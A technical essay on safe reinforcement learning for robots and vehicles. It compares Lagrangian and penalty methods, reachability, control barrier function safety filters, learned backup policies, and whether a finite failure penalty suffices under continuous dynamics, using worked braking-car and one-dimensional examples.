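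The Lagrangian method also does not settle on this policy if it retrains the agent fully after each change in λ. While λ is below 10, the agent always leaves, and its risk of 0.1 exceeds the limit by 0.09. Once λ is above 10, the agent never leaves, and its risk of zero is 0.01 below the limit. The multiplier therefore rises nine times as fast as it falls, and in the long run about one round in ten produces a policy that always leaves. The average risk over all rounds equals the limit, but an engineer who deploys the last policy gets one that either always leaves or never leaves.

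Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, criticise guarantees about averages over training because violations in some rounds can be offset by caution in others. Also, averaging the weights of several neural networks does not in general give a network with their average behaviour.

### When the permitted risk is zero

Defenders of penalties can reply that the difficulty comes from permitting some risk. With a limit of zero, the only acceptable policy in the example is never to leave, and every penalty above 10 selects it. More generally, a large enough penalty enforces a zero limit under the conditions of the theorem on sufficient penalties, because a zero-risk problem is an ordinary one confined to the viability kernel. Such a problem has an optimal policy that is deterministic and does not depend on where the agent is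 likely to start. With a positive limit, the optimal policy may have to be random and depend on the likely starting states, because the agent must decide where to take the risk it is allowed.

Whether a fixed penalty can replace the constraint therefore depends first on whether the designer tolerates any violations. A fixed penalty may be enough for a designer who accepts no collisions with pedestrians, but a delivery company that accepts a certain rate of scratched bumpers needs a constraint.

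That designer might still use a multiplier to find the penalty. With a limit of zero, the update becomes λ + βJ_c. Costs are never negative, so λ rises after every failure and never falls. If λ passes the sufficient penalty and the agent then stops failing, λ stays constant and acts as a fixed penalty. If the agent keeps some randomness in its actions and still fails occasionally, λ grows without bound.

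The standard theory does not cover this case, because no policy can have a cost strictly below zero and so Slater's condition fails. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) gives the usual bound on the multiplier:

λ* ≤ (best constrained return − return of a policy with room to spare) / (that policy's margin below the limit).

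The bound grows to infinity as the margin shrinks to zero. A finite λ* may still exist, since Slater's condition is sufficient for strong duality but not necessary. Wolf and colleagues note that for linear constraints, it is enough that some policy meets the limit. With finitely many states and actions, a limit on expected cost is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. But *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that without Slater's condition, an algorithm that learns from recorded data cannot ensure zero violation. In robot simulations, *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) found Lagrangian training unstable when the cost limit was zero.

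In practice, programmers cap the multiplier. The agent with the faulty cost estimates had a cap of 100. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) works out how high a cap must be for any reduction in cost to outweigh any gain in reward:

λ_max > R_max / [(1 − γ) · γᵀ · H · P_min].

Here R_max is the highest reward, T the step at which the cost arises, H the smallest difference between two cost values, and P_min the smallest probability of reaching a state, as estimated from samples. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99, T = 100, H = 1 and P_min = 0.001, the cap must exceed about 273,000. As in the formula for p*, dividing by γᵀ compensates for the delay before the failure. The formula also divides by P_min because an action that leads to failure once in a thousand attempts needs a penalty a thousand times higher to deter the agent as much as if failure were certain. If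 states vary continuously, there may be no smallest probability, and the formula then gives no finite cap.

### Charging only for the excess

A penalty can pick out the policy that leaves 10% of the time if it applies to the amount by which the risk exceeds the limit. The agent then maximises

θ − k · max(0, 0.1θ − 0.01).

There is no penalty up to θ = 0.1, so leaving more often increases the return. Beyond that point, each additional unit of risk adds 10 to the return but incurs a penalty of k, so for any k above 10 the best choice is θ = 0.1. This penalty is therefore exact. In general, the coefficient of an exact penalty like this one has to exceed λ*, the rate at which return increases with risk at the limit.

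Squaring the excess removes this property, as in the earlier example with x ≤ 1. Return rises in proportion to cost here, so the excess that maximizes the penalized return is λ*/(2k).

| Penalty in the two-state example | Best θ | Discounted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 9 for each failure | 1 | 0.1 |
| 11 for each failure | 0 | 0 |
| 11 × excess risk | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 500 × square of excess risk | 0.2 | 0.02 |
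| 5,000 × square of excess risk | 0.11 | 0.011 |

The exact penalty on the excess is no longer an ordinary reward, because whether a failure is penalized depends on how often the policy fails across many runs. The agent cannot tell this from its current state, so the algorithm has to estimate J_c from batches of runs. This complication disappears when the limit is zero, because the excess is then the risk itself and k is the failure penalty p.

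### What three recent methods prove

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that most penalties start only after the agent has broken the limit. Their method, IP3O, applies a penalty proportional to the excess above the limit and a bonus below it. The bonus grows with the margin but levels off at a value α, which is meant to encourage the agent to turn back early without making it too cautious. They state a theorem that the method converges to a solution of the constrained problem if the coefficient k is at least λ*.

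The bonus conflicts with that theorem. Just below the limit, the bonus changes as steeply as the penalty does just above it, so when k is greater than λ*, the agent's gain from lowering its cost a little further exceeds the lost return. The proof requires that k times the bonus never exceed λ* times the margin, but it does close to the limit. If return falls in proportion to cost, the optimum lies α · ln(k/λ*) below the limit. For a limit of 25, α = 0.5 and k equal to twice λ*, the optimum is 0.35 below the limit, which is harmless. In the two-state example, where the permitted risk is tiny compared with α, a coefficient of 11 makes the agent never leave and so lose all of its return. The error makes the agent too cautious, and a second theorem by Hazra and colleagues does allow for some loss of return.

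*CSPO* combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty. While the agent is over the limit, the effective price of cost is

λ + αw · (excess),

where α now sets how forcefully the method corrects a violation. The weight w is small where a slight change in the policy alters the cost a great deal, which reduces overshooting. At the limit the quadratic part vanishes and λ alone holds the agent back, so the coefficient does not have to be infinite. The combined problem has the same candidate solutions as the original, meaning the policies that satisfy the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum (the KKT conditions). The convergence proof leads to an approximate candidate of this kind, which need not be the best policy. It also assumes that some policy stays below the limit with room to spare, which rules out a limit of zero.

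On a navigation task called PointGoal, CSPO agents finished with an average cost of 23.7, which counts as success on this benchmark because the limit is 25. Each unsafe step adds one point, so the agents took almost 24 unsafe steps in an average episode.

Wolf and colleagues' method, Policy Gradient Penalty, uses a purely quadratic penalty. The agent's objective is to visit states and actions as evenly as possible, rather than to earn a task reward. Their guarantee applies to the final policy rather than to an average over training. Under strong duality, that policy's expected shortfall in the objective and its expected excess over the limit are both within a tolerance that the designer chooses. The penalty coefficient has to grow in proportion to 1/tolerance, which is consistent with the formula λ*/(2k). The number of training runs in the proof grows with the sixth power of 1/tolerance,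 so halving the tolerance multiplies the number of runs by about 64.

The proof covers only finite sets of states and actions. Wolf and colleagues also tested the method on a continuous task in which a cart must swing up a pole without leaving its track. Over the last 500 rounds of training, about 94% of the policies were within 0.01 of meeting the limit, compared with 53% for a method that used a multiplier.

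All three methods control expected cost, so even an agent that meets the limit perfectly can fail on individual runs.

### A condition on every state

A strict enough limit on unsafe steps can make an agent likely to stay safe for a whole trajectory. Paternain and colleagues show that if the expected discounted number of unsafe steps is at most γᵀδ, where γ is the discount factor, the agent stays safe through step T with probability at least 1 − δ. For 99% safety over 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, that limit is about 0.0000004. The customary limit of 25 on the expected undiscounted number does not bound the probability that an unsafe step occurs.

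*Reachability* methods replace the sum with the worst moment. Let h(s) be the distance from state s to the failure set, with a negative sign inside it. The value of a state is then the largest minimum distance that any policy can maintain:

V_h(s) = max over policies of (the lowest h along the trajectory).

The car needs 16 metres to stop, so at 20 metres its value is 4 metres. At 10 metres, no policy keeps the value above zero. In a deterministic system, V_h(s) is the smaller of h(s) and the best V_h among the possible next states, so an algorithm can learn V_h step by step, much as it learns Q. A single collision makes the minimum zero or lower, even if the other 999 steps are safe. The definition also has no discounting, so a late collision counts as much as an early one.

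A safety condition that applies separately to every state in principle needs a separate multiplier for each one. In unrecoverable states no policy can satisfy the condition, so those multipliers would rise forever. RESPO, the algorithm in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore learns to estimate the probability that the agent will reach the failure set from each state. Where the estimate is 1, the multiplier has no effect and the agent only tries to reduce its cost. Elsewhere, the multiplier weighs cost against return, and the limit on cost is zero.

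Reachability methods, like a sufficient failure penalty, aim to keep the agent out of the failure set from every state where that is possible. They learn safety as a separate function, so changing the task reward does not move the boundary between safe and unrecoverable states. Such a change can move the boundary if a designer infers it from the values of a penalised problem instead. But if the learned safety function rates an unrecoverable state as safe, a policy trained on it can still enter that state and fail.

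## The view that safety must be enforced or certified outside the reward

Penalties and constraints influence a network only through training, which does not guarantee that the finished network is safe in every state. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons for doubting constrained methods in particular. The methods' estimates of future cost can be wrong, as happened with the Lagrangian agent described earlier. Even with correct estimates, the optimisation can stop at a policy that breaks the constraint in some states. The second problem also affects penalties of any size.

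Testing cannot guarantee that a trained policy avoids unsafe states. If a policy gets through 10,000 randomly chosen episodes without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence. The rate could be higher in situations that the tests did not include.

An engineer could instead try to prove that the finished network is safe. Krasowski and colleagues leave such proofs out of their survey because they want safety during training as well. A proof can also succeed only if the network is safe. The methods they cover restrict the agent's actions, usually with a *safety filter*, which checks each action before the robot carries it out. The filter provides the guarantee, which holds whatever the network outputs.

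### Replacing, projecting or masking actions

A filter needs a test for whether an action is safe in the current state. The test may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. Krasowski and colleagues sorted 47 published methods by how they handle unsafe actions.

Suppose the car's network outputs an acceleration of 3 m/s², but the test accepts only values from −8 to 0. *Action replacement* substitutes a safe action, either from an emergency controller (full braking) or at random from the accepted range. *Action projection* picks the accepted action closest to the output, here zero. *Action masking* prevents the network from choosing an unsafe action.

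Masking is simple when the agent chooses from a short list, because the program can delete the unsafe options. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling the network's output so that its full range fits inside the accepted one. In their version, the rescaled range must have the same centre as the full range. The car's full range, −8 to 3, is centred on −2.5, so the rescaled range would be −5 to 0 and the car could no longer brake fully. Nearer the pedestrian, where the test accepts only braking harder than 2.5 m/s², no suitable range exists.

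They compared the three approaches on an inverted pendulum and a simplified quadrotor, using five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. None of the filtered agents ever broke a safety limit, even during training, while unfiltered agents kept breaking them after their rewards had levelled off. Replacement earned the highest reward on average, and adding a penalty for each rejected action raised it further.

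### Control barrier functions

Checking that the next state is outside the failure set is not enough, because it could be an unrecoverable state. A *control barrier function* h gives every state a number, chosen so that the system can remain for ever among the states where h is at least zero, and so that none of those states is a failure. The distance to the pedestrian, d, will not do, because it is still positive in unrecoverable states. A suitable choice is

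h = d − v²/16,

the distance that would remain after full braking. (At h = 0 the car stops just as it touches the pedestrian, so a designer would add a margin.)

The filter limits how quickly h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −κh,

where κ is a positive constant. The closer the car is to the boundary, the more slowly h may fall, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. Since d shrinks at the rate v, and v changes at the rate a, dh/dt equals −v − va/8. The condition therefore becomes

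a ≤ 8κh/v − 8.

With κ = 4 per second, a car travelling at 16 m/s may hold its speed at 20 metres but not accelerate. At 18 metres it has to brake at 4 m/s² or more, and at 16 metres it has to brake fully. As long as h is not negative, the car can comply, because the condition never requires more than full braking.

The condition is linear in a, as it is for any *control-affine* system, in which the action enters the rate of change of the state linearly. For a robot with several motors, the filter can then find the closest permitted action by solving a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

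Finding h is much harder than using it. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis can compute the viability kernel on a grid of states, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four. Searching for h among polynomials also scales poorly and often finds a region much smaller than the kernel.

### Backup policies

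A filter can simulate an escape instead of searching for h. A *backup policy* is a fixed rule for bringing the system to safety, such as braking fully. It must end in a *base region*, where a known controller can keep the system safe forever. For the car, the base region could be the states in which it is stopped some distance short of the pedestrian.

The *recoverable set* contains every state from which the backup policy reaches the base region within time T without entering the failure set. All these states belong to the viability kernel, because starting from any of them, the backup policy followed by the base controller keeps the system safe.

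The simulation also supplies a barrier function. Its value is the smaller of the minimum distance from failure during the simulated escape and the margin by which the escape ends inside the base region. For the car, the minimum distance during full braking is d − v²/16, so the simulation produces the earlier formula without anyone having to derive it.

With a poor backup policy, the filter remains safe but becomes more restrictive. If the backup policy brakes at only half strength, the simulated stop takes twice the distance, so the filter intervenes much earlier than necessary. A short T has a similar effect. With T = 1 second and full braking, the recoverable set contains no state with a speed above 8 m/s, even if the pedestrian is a kilometre away.

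### How PS2-RL learns its backup policy

Engineers usually design backup policies by hand, but PS2-RL, the method of Yun and colleagues, trains one with reinforcement learning. In their main test, a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables tries to follow a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 metres, above the safety ceiling of 3 metres. The reward depends only on following the loop, so the task conflicts directly with safety.

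The method starts from a small base region around a steady hover at 2 metres. Near the hover, the dynamics are almost linear, so standard control theory provides a linear controller and a quadratic function xᵀPx that decreases under that controller, where x is the deviation from the hover. The base region is the set of states where xᵀPx ≤ c. If c is small enough, the controller's commands stay within the motors' limits, the whole region lies below the ceiling, and a quadrotor that starts inside it never leaves. Yun and colleagues used c = 8, which keeps the quadrotor within about half a metre of its hover height.

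Next, they train a network to return to this region. It receives a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing if it fails first. With a discount factor β, a safe return in N steps gives a discounted reward of β^N, so the network learns to return quickly. This policy needs no certificate because if it would crash from some state, the simulated escape fails and that state is not in the recoverable set.

The learned policy brought the quadrotor back within two seconds from 84% of the tested states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed controller. For states just below the ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%. A simpler driving task, with three state variables, allowed the recoverable set to be compared with a viability kernel computed on a grid. With a three-second horizon, the recoverable set covered 98% of the kernel at the one speed checked.

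At each step, the program simulates two seconds of the backup policy from the current state and calculates how a small change in the current action would alter the result, without computing the recoverable set explicitly. A *projection layer* at the end of the task network then outputs the action closest to the network's proposal that satisfies the barrier conditions along the whole simulated path. For the quadrotor, the layer chooses four numbers subject to 110 inequalities, which takes 0.62 of the 20 milliseconds available. The task network trains with the layer in place, so the training algorithm can take the layer's corrections into account.

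The main calculation grows with the cube of the number of state variables, far more slowly than the exponential growth of a grid, but Yun and colleagues tried no more than ten variables.

### A guarantee that does not depend on training

Yun and colleagues prove that if the robot starts in the recoverable set, the projection layer keeps it out of the failure set at every step, for any task network. When the robot is in the recoverable set, the backup policy's action is always permitted, so the layer has at least one permitted action to output. Any permitted action keeps the robot in the recoverable set, which contains no failures, so the same argument applies at the next step.

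This argument does not depend on the reward or the training, so a network with random weights would be just as safe, though it would fly badly. The theorem on sufficient penalties, by contrast, covers only exactly optimal policies.

PS2-RL can reduce task performance because it finds the best policy only among those that its backup policy certifies, whereas a sufficient penalty lets the agent use the whole viability kernel. If the best safe policy passes through states from which the backup policy cannot return in time, the PS2-RL agent must use a policy that performs worse.

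To test the layer's contribution, Yun and colleagues took the trained quadrotor network that followed the loop best and flew it for 1,000 episodes with the layer and 1,000 without. They also added the layer to a network trained without any safety mechanism.

| Task network | Layer in use | Episodes below the ceiling | Average excess height | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the layer | Yes | 100% | 0 m | 0.63 m/s |
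| Trained with the layer | No | 0% | 0.49 m | 2.11 m/s |
| Trained without the layer | Yes | 100% | 0 m | 1.12 m/s |

Without the layer, the network exceeded the ceiling by almost exactly as much as the loop does. It had apparently learned to aim for the loop and rely on the layer to keep it below the ceiling. The experiment involved only one such network, but it shows that an agent can train without an accident and still be unsafe by itself. Removing the layer to save computing time would leave a policy that failed in every episode, whereas a heavily penalised agent that never had a layer almost always stayed below the ceiling.

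### What the guarantee depends on

The robot has to start in the recoverable set. If it starts outside, or a gust of wind pushes it out, there may be no permitted action left.

The base region also has to be valid. Yun and colleagues prove that a small enough valid region exists around any suitable equilibrium. For the region they used with the quadrotor, they report checking the motor limits and the ceiling, but they don't report checking that xᵀPx keeps shrinking under the full nonlinear dynamics.

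Barrier conditions apply in continuous time, while a controller holds each action until its next update. Suppose the car updates ten times a second and its filter uses κ = 20. When the car is at 16.8 metres and moving at 16 m/s, the condition allows it to hold its speed. A tenth of a second later it is at 15.2 metres and can no longer stop in time. With κ = 4, the filter would have required braking at 6.4 m/s², and the car would have remained in the kernel. The theorem therefore assumes that updates are frequent enough. It also assumes that the constraints hold exactly, whereas the software checks them at a finite number of points and solves the quadratic program only to within a small tolerance.

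The most demanding assumption is that the dynamics are deterministic and known. Suppose rain halves the car's braking power but the filter still uses the dry-road value. It will allow a speed of 16 m/s at 17 metres, although the car can no longer stop in time and would hit the pedestrian at about 11 m/s even under full braking. The quadrotor experiments do not test for such errors because the simulator and the filter used the same equations. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work.

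According to Krasowski and colleagues, a filter can provide a hard guarantee without an exact model if its model covers everything the real system might do. The test must then check every possible next state instead of a single prediction. For the car, this could mean always assuming wet brakes, which is safe but makes the car leave its wet-road stopping distance on dry roads too. Some methods reduce this caution by learning the size of the disturbances from data. Another method tracks several candidate models and remains safe as long as one of them is correct. If the disturbances have no known limit, only a probabilistic guarantee is possible.

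A penalised agent that trains on real roads can learn how wet brakes behave, though it will crash sometimes while learning. But most robots train in simulators, and an agent that has trained only with simulated dry brakes is no better prepared for rain than the filter is.

### Guiding a planner with a penalised agent

A designer can use a penalty to teach the agent where to go and a separate mechanism to check the next second or so. Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues did this in *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) for a small car with a laser scanner and an aeroplane with a depth camera. They first trained an actor and a critic in simulation, with a penalty of 1,000 for the car and 1,500 for the aeroplane for breaking a constraint, such as flying too close to an obstacle.

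On the aeroplane, a planner takes over during flight. Every tenth of a second, it starts from the actor's proposed actions for the next 1.1 seconds, simulates 1,024 random variations, and uses the critic to evaluate the state each would leave the aircraft in. It looks for a plan that, with 95% confidence, has at most a 10% probability of breaking a constraint. The plan must also lower the critic's estimate of future cost, so that the aircraft doesn't stay safe by making no progress.

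This guarantee is much weaker than PS2-RL's. It covers only one short plan and depends on what the camera has seen, and Polevoy and colleagues state that it does not extend to the whole flight. But it allows for random disturbances and does not require a map of the obstacles.

In 100 simulated rooms, the aeroplane reached its goal without breaking a constraint in 90% of flights with the combination and 81% with the actor alone. When a horizontal obstacle was added, which was absent from the actor's training, the figures fell to 76% and 46%. In tests on a real aeroplane with ten arrangements of obstacles, the combination succeeded eight times and the actor alone four times.

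When the planner started from its own previous plan instead of the actor's proposal, success in the simulated rooms dropped from 90% to 3%. Polevoy and colleagues suggest that the critic's estimates are unreliable for flight paths that differ greatly from the actor's.

They also tested the real car with an actor and critic trained on the wrong wheelbase, 0.5 metres instead of 0.33. The actor alone broke a constraint in 6 of 20 trials. With the planner, the car never broke a constraint, though it got stuck in 4 trials. The planner had the correct wheelbase, so this shows that accurate planning can make up for a flawed training simulator, but not what happens when the planner's own model is wrong.

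Polevoy and colleagues also analyse why a penalised agent should be a good guide. Let J_task(π) be the expected discounted task cost of a policy π, J_c(π) its expected discounted amount of constraint violation, and C the penalty weight. If π* is optimal for the penalised problem, then for any other policy π,

J_task(π*) + C·J_c(π*) ≤ J_task(π) + C·J_c(π).

Since task costs are never negative, it follows that

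J_c(π*) ≤ J_c(π) + J_task(π)/C.

If π causes almost no violation, the optimal policy must also cause almost no violation as C grows, because the last term shrinks towards zero. Its next action must therefore be close to one that satisfies the constraint, since actions further away would cause more violation than this bound allows. If the value function is continuous, actions close enough to the optimal one still reduce the expected future cost. So for a large enough penalty, there is a nearby action that satisfies the constraint and still reduces that cost. Under further assumptions, the same holds for a plan of several steps.

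This result is weaker than the theorem on sufficient penalties, since it allows the optimal action to break the constraint. That is enough for a planner, which can search the neighbourhood for a better action. However, the proof assumes that a single definition of "nearby" works for all the policies it considers, which is not obvious, since a larger penalty can make the value function steeper around obstacles. The result also applies only to the optimal penalised policy, not to the trained actor. Polevoy and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far the learned values are from the true ones.

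They tested the idea by training 13 agents with increasing penalties to steer a simulated vehicle through closely spaced obstacles. The vehicle could reach its goal at smaller penalties with the planner than with the actor alone. Safety improved further when the planner discarded any proposal from the actor that would break a constraint and started from its own previous plan instead.

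## Whether a sufficient penalty exists when states vary continuously

Both theorems on sufficient penalties assume a single upper limit on the time to failure, T_f, for all unrecoverable states. The braking car satisfies this assumption, but the usual models of balancing robots do not. From an unrecoverable state, such a robot can delay its fall longer the closer it is to the edge of the viability kernel. This delay has no upper limit, so discounting can shrink a penalty of any size to almost nothing.

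### Why smooth dynamics allow long delays

Engineers usually work with *Lipschitz* dynamics, in which the rates of change at two states under the same action differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the states. The distance between two trajectories that use the same actions then grows by at most a factor of e^(Lt) over time t.

Suppose the agent could stay safe from some state on the edge of the kernel, always keeping at least a distance η from the failure set. An agent that starts a distance δ away, just outside the kernel, can copy those actions. It stays within δe^(Lt) of the safe trajectory, so it cannot fail before

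t = (1/L) · ln(η/δ).

This time grows without limit as δ shrinks. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that in continuous time their assumption requires non-Lipschitz dynamics. Their robot on a shelf meets this requirement because its motion changes abruptly at the ledge. It can stand still on the shelf, but a millimetre past the ledge it falls at a fixed speed.

The concession is slightly too broad, since the car has Lipschitz dynamics and a bounded time to failure. If it brakes at the last possible moment, it comes to rest just as it touches the pedestrian, so η is zero and the argument above gives no delay. De Doná and Lévine (2013), in *On Barriers in State and Input Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, describe the same behaviour in a particle that a limited force has to keep out of a forbidden region, where the last permissible trajectories meet the boundary at a tangent. Long delays arise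 where the last safe trajectory stays well clear of failure, as it does for a robot leaning as far as it can without falling.

### An unstable system in one dimension

A simple example shows what this does to the penalty. Let the state x change at the rate

dx/dt = x + u,

where the agent chooses u between −1 and 1. The system fails when |x| reaches 2. Until then the agent earns reward at the rate max(x, 0), and after failure it earns nothing.

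The viability kernel is the interval from −1 to 1, because beyond those points even the strongest push cannot stop x from moving farther from zero. The best safe policy is to move x to 1 and hold it there with u = −1. Starting from x = 1, this policy earns 1 per unit of time, for a discounted total of τ.

Now suppose the agent overshoots to 1 + δ and then pushes back as hard as it can. The overshoot grows as δeᵗ, so the agent fails after T = ln(1/δ). That is 4.6 units of time for an overshoot of 0.01 and 13.8 for an overshoot of one millionth. Until it fails, it earns more than it would at x = 1. If τ is not exactly 1, the extra reward is

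∫₀ᵀ δeᵗ · e^(−t/τ) dt = [τ/(τ − 1)] · (δ^(1/τ) − δ).

In return, it pays the penalty and gives up all later rewards. Discounting multiplies both by e^(−T/τ), which equals δ^(1/τ), so the loss is

(τ + p) · δ^(1/τ).

If τ is less than 1, δ^(1/τ) shrinks faster than δ, so the gain exceeds the loss when the overshoot is small enough. With τ = 0.5, the gain is δ − δ² and the loss is (p + 0.5)δ², so the gain is larger for any overshoot smaller than 1/(p + 1.5). At p = 100, the best overshoot is about 0.005, and the agent earns about 0.5% more than the best safe policy and fails after 5.3 units of time. Raising p to 1,000,000 only delays the failure to 14.5 units, because the agent still overshoots by about 0.0000005.

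At τ = 1, the extra reward is δ · ln(1/δ) and the loss is (1 + p)δ, so the extra reward exceeds the loss for any overshoot δ below e^(−(1+p)). This threshold is positive for every finite p, so again no finite penalty is sufficient.

If τ is greater than 1, the penalty outlasts the discounting. The loss is always larger than the gain if p is at least τ/(τ − 1) − τ, and every optimal policy is safe if

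p > max(0, τ/(τ − 1) − τ).

This threshold is about 100 at τ = 1.01, 9.9 at τ = 1.1 and 1.5 at τ = 1.5. From τ = 2 upwards, any positive penalty is enough. (It has to be positive because of the other edge. At x = −1 the agent earns nothing whether it holds its position or fails, so without a penalty it has no reason to prefer safety.)

Whatever the agent does, x is at most 1 + e^(−s) when failure at x = 2 is s units of time away. So no policy that leaves x = 1 and fails at time T can earn more extra reward than the formula gives. If the agent starts elsewhere in the kernel, it can follow the unsafe policy up to that policy's last pass through x = 1 and then stay there.

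The time to failure is unbounded at every τ, but a sufficient penalty still exists for τ above 1. The bounded-time assumption is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The zeroth-order condition is not necessary either. It fails here at every penalty because states just beyond x = 1 have values close to τ, while the value at x = −1 is zero.

In this example, raising τ from 1 to 1.1 achieves what no increase in the penalty can. The threshold is where the discount rate, 1/τ, equals the rate at which an overshoot grows. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) arrives at the same comparison for a discounted form of the reachability value function described earlier. Over an infinite horizon, its proof guarantees a limit on the steepness of this function only if the discount rate is at least L. Such a limit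 weakens a penalty, because a small step out of the kernel can then reduce the value only slightly. In the example with τ above 1, the value drops infinitely steeply at the edge, though without a jump.

### Time steps and grids

The difficulty remains if the agent acts in discrete steps. Suppose it holds each action for 0.1 units of time. When it pushes back as hard as it can, the overshoot still grows by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.105, per step. An overshoot of 0.001 takes 70 steps to reach failure, and one of 0.000001 takes 139. No finite penalty works if γ times the growth factor is at most 1, which is again the condition that τ is at most 1. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses nearly the same condition, γL < 1 with L now measured per step, to limit the steepness of a learned safety value.

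Dividing the states into a finite grid removes the difficulty, but only artificially. If the agent could avoid failure for more steps than there are unrecoverable grid points, it would have to visit one of them twice. It could then repeat the loop forever, so that point would be recoverable, a contradiction. T_f therefore cannot exceed the number of grid points.

Massiani and colleagues rely on a grid for their satellite example. They note that the satellite's continuous equations violate their assumption, while the version on a grid satisfies it "trivially". The long delays arise about 3.1 units from the planet, where full outward thrust exactly balances the other forces. A satellite that drifts slightly inwards from there can delay its crash for a long time. The proofs in their 2025 paper also assume finite sets of states and actions.

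A grid can make an insufficient penalty look sufficient. Suppose a grid rules out overshoots smaller than h but is otherwise accurate. The table gives the penalty that the one-dimensional system then appears to need.

| Smallest overshoot h | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 998.5 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.000001 | about 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 6.8 |
| No grid | none is enough | none is enough | 9.9 |

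At τ = 0.5, a penalty of 100 is sufficient on the coarsest grid but not on a grid ten times finer. Repeating the calculation on finer grids is therefore a useful check, although a slow increase in the required penalty is hard to interpret. At τ = 1, the required penalty grows without limit as the grid gets finer, but even at h = 0.000001 it is less than twice the figure for τ = 1.1, which does have a limit.

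### Whether real failures take that long

Massiani and colleagues reply that Lipschitz models are wrong about the delay. These models work well inside the kernel, where a controller normally operates, but they often predict unbounded times to failure that nobody observes. Their examples include the linear inverted pendulum, a common model of walking robots in which a robot can take arbitrarily many steps before an unavoidable fall. But in numerical studies of this and similar models, a robot that can avoid falling can always stop within two steps, and Massiani and colleagues report that the same is true of real robots.

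Their other example is the landing honeybee, which slows down so that in theory it should never touch down, but it does land because its extended legs reach the surface first. This comparison is less convincing because the bee's delay builds up at the end of its approach, whereas a balancing robot's delay builds up at the start, near the edge of the kernel. In the one-dimensional system, moving the failure boundary from 2 to 1.9 shortens each delay by only about 0.1.

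Limited precision is a better reason to expect short delays. The linear inverted pendulum has an unstable part of the same form as the example, with a unit of time equal to √(h/g), where h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of one metre, this is 0.32 seconds. Even a robot that could balance to within one millionth of the distance to failure would fall within about 4.4 seconds. Sensors and motors are far less precise, so a bound of a few seconds on T_f seems reasonable for a real humanoid.

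Judging by the same figure, many humanoids seem to meet the condition anyway. *Bridging the Gap*, described earlier, trained its legged robots with discount times of about 0.66 and 2 seconds, both longer than 0.32 seconds. A system that becomes unstable more slowly needs a longer discount time. If deviations take a minute to grow by a factor of e and the controller acts 50 times a second, γ has to exceed about 0.9997.

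Real failure times only partly answer the objection, because most robots learn in simulators. The optimal policy for a simulator can exploit any delay the simulator allows, even one a real robot could not achieve. If the simulator is too precise, a penalty that would be sufficient on hardware may be too small in training.

An experiment in the 2025 paper by Massiani and colleagues resembles the one-dimensional example. A simulated pendulum starts upright and fails if it tilts beyond 90 degrees. The reward encourages a tilt of 40 degrees, which the motor is too weak to hold. With a penalty of 90, the trained agents tilted the pendulum towards the target but kept it inside the kernel. The result is encouraging, but the penalty was not the only cause, because the training algorithm also rewarded random actions, which pushed the agents back from the kernel's edge.

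### Moving the penalty closer

As described earlier, designers can shorten the delay by penalising a warning state that comes before failure. Massiani and colleagues allow any non-negative cost whose expected discounted total is positive exactly when a policy is unsafe.

Suppose the warning in the one-dimensional system comes at x = 1.1 instead of 2. An overshoot of δ now takes ln(0.1/δ) to reach the warning, 2.3 units of time less than before. At τ = 0.5 this makes the penalty 100 times more effective, but the delay still grows without limit as δ shrinks, so a small enough overshoot still benefits the agent. If the penalty applies as soon as the agent passes x = 1, any value above 1/6 is sufficient. A very small penalty is therefore enough if the designer knows exactly where the kernel ends, and otherwise no finite penalty is.

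Since designers rarely know that, they may prefer a margin that is certain to reach into the kernel. Suppose the designer treats |x| ≥ 0.9 as failure and ends the episode there. The agent can turn back from any |x| below 0.9, so it is never in a state that is doomed but has not yet failed. Any positive penalty is then enough, and the agent gives up slightly more than 10% of its reward. If the margin stops short of the kernel, for example with failure at 1.1, the delay remains unbounded and the restriction brings no benefit.

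De Doná and Lévine point out that a buffer in front of a forbidden region has to depend on the particle's velocity as well as its position. For the car, a buffer that covered every unrecoverable state would have to be 16 metres deep at 16 m/s but only one metre deep at 4 m/s. If the designer used 16 metres at every speed, the car could never pull up close to the pedestrian, even when moving very slowly.

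### Cancelling the discount

Another remedy is to make late failures as expensive as early ones. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, train a separate network to judge which actions are safe. On each safe step it receives a reward between 0 and 1, which increases with the distance from the failure set. If the agent fails at step t, the network receives

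−1/[γᵗ(1 − γ)].

Discounting multiplies this penalty by γᵗ, so a failure always subtracts 1/(1 − γ) from the episode's discounted total. The safe steps before it add up to less than that, so the total is negative if the run ever fails, however late, and positive if it stays safe. The filter allows the task policy's action if that action's learned value is above a threshold, which is zero in theory, and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest value.

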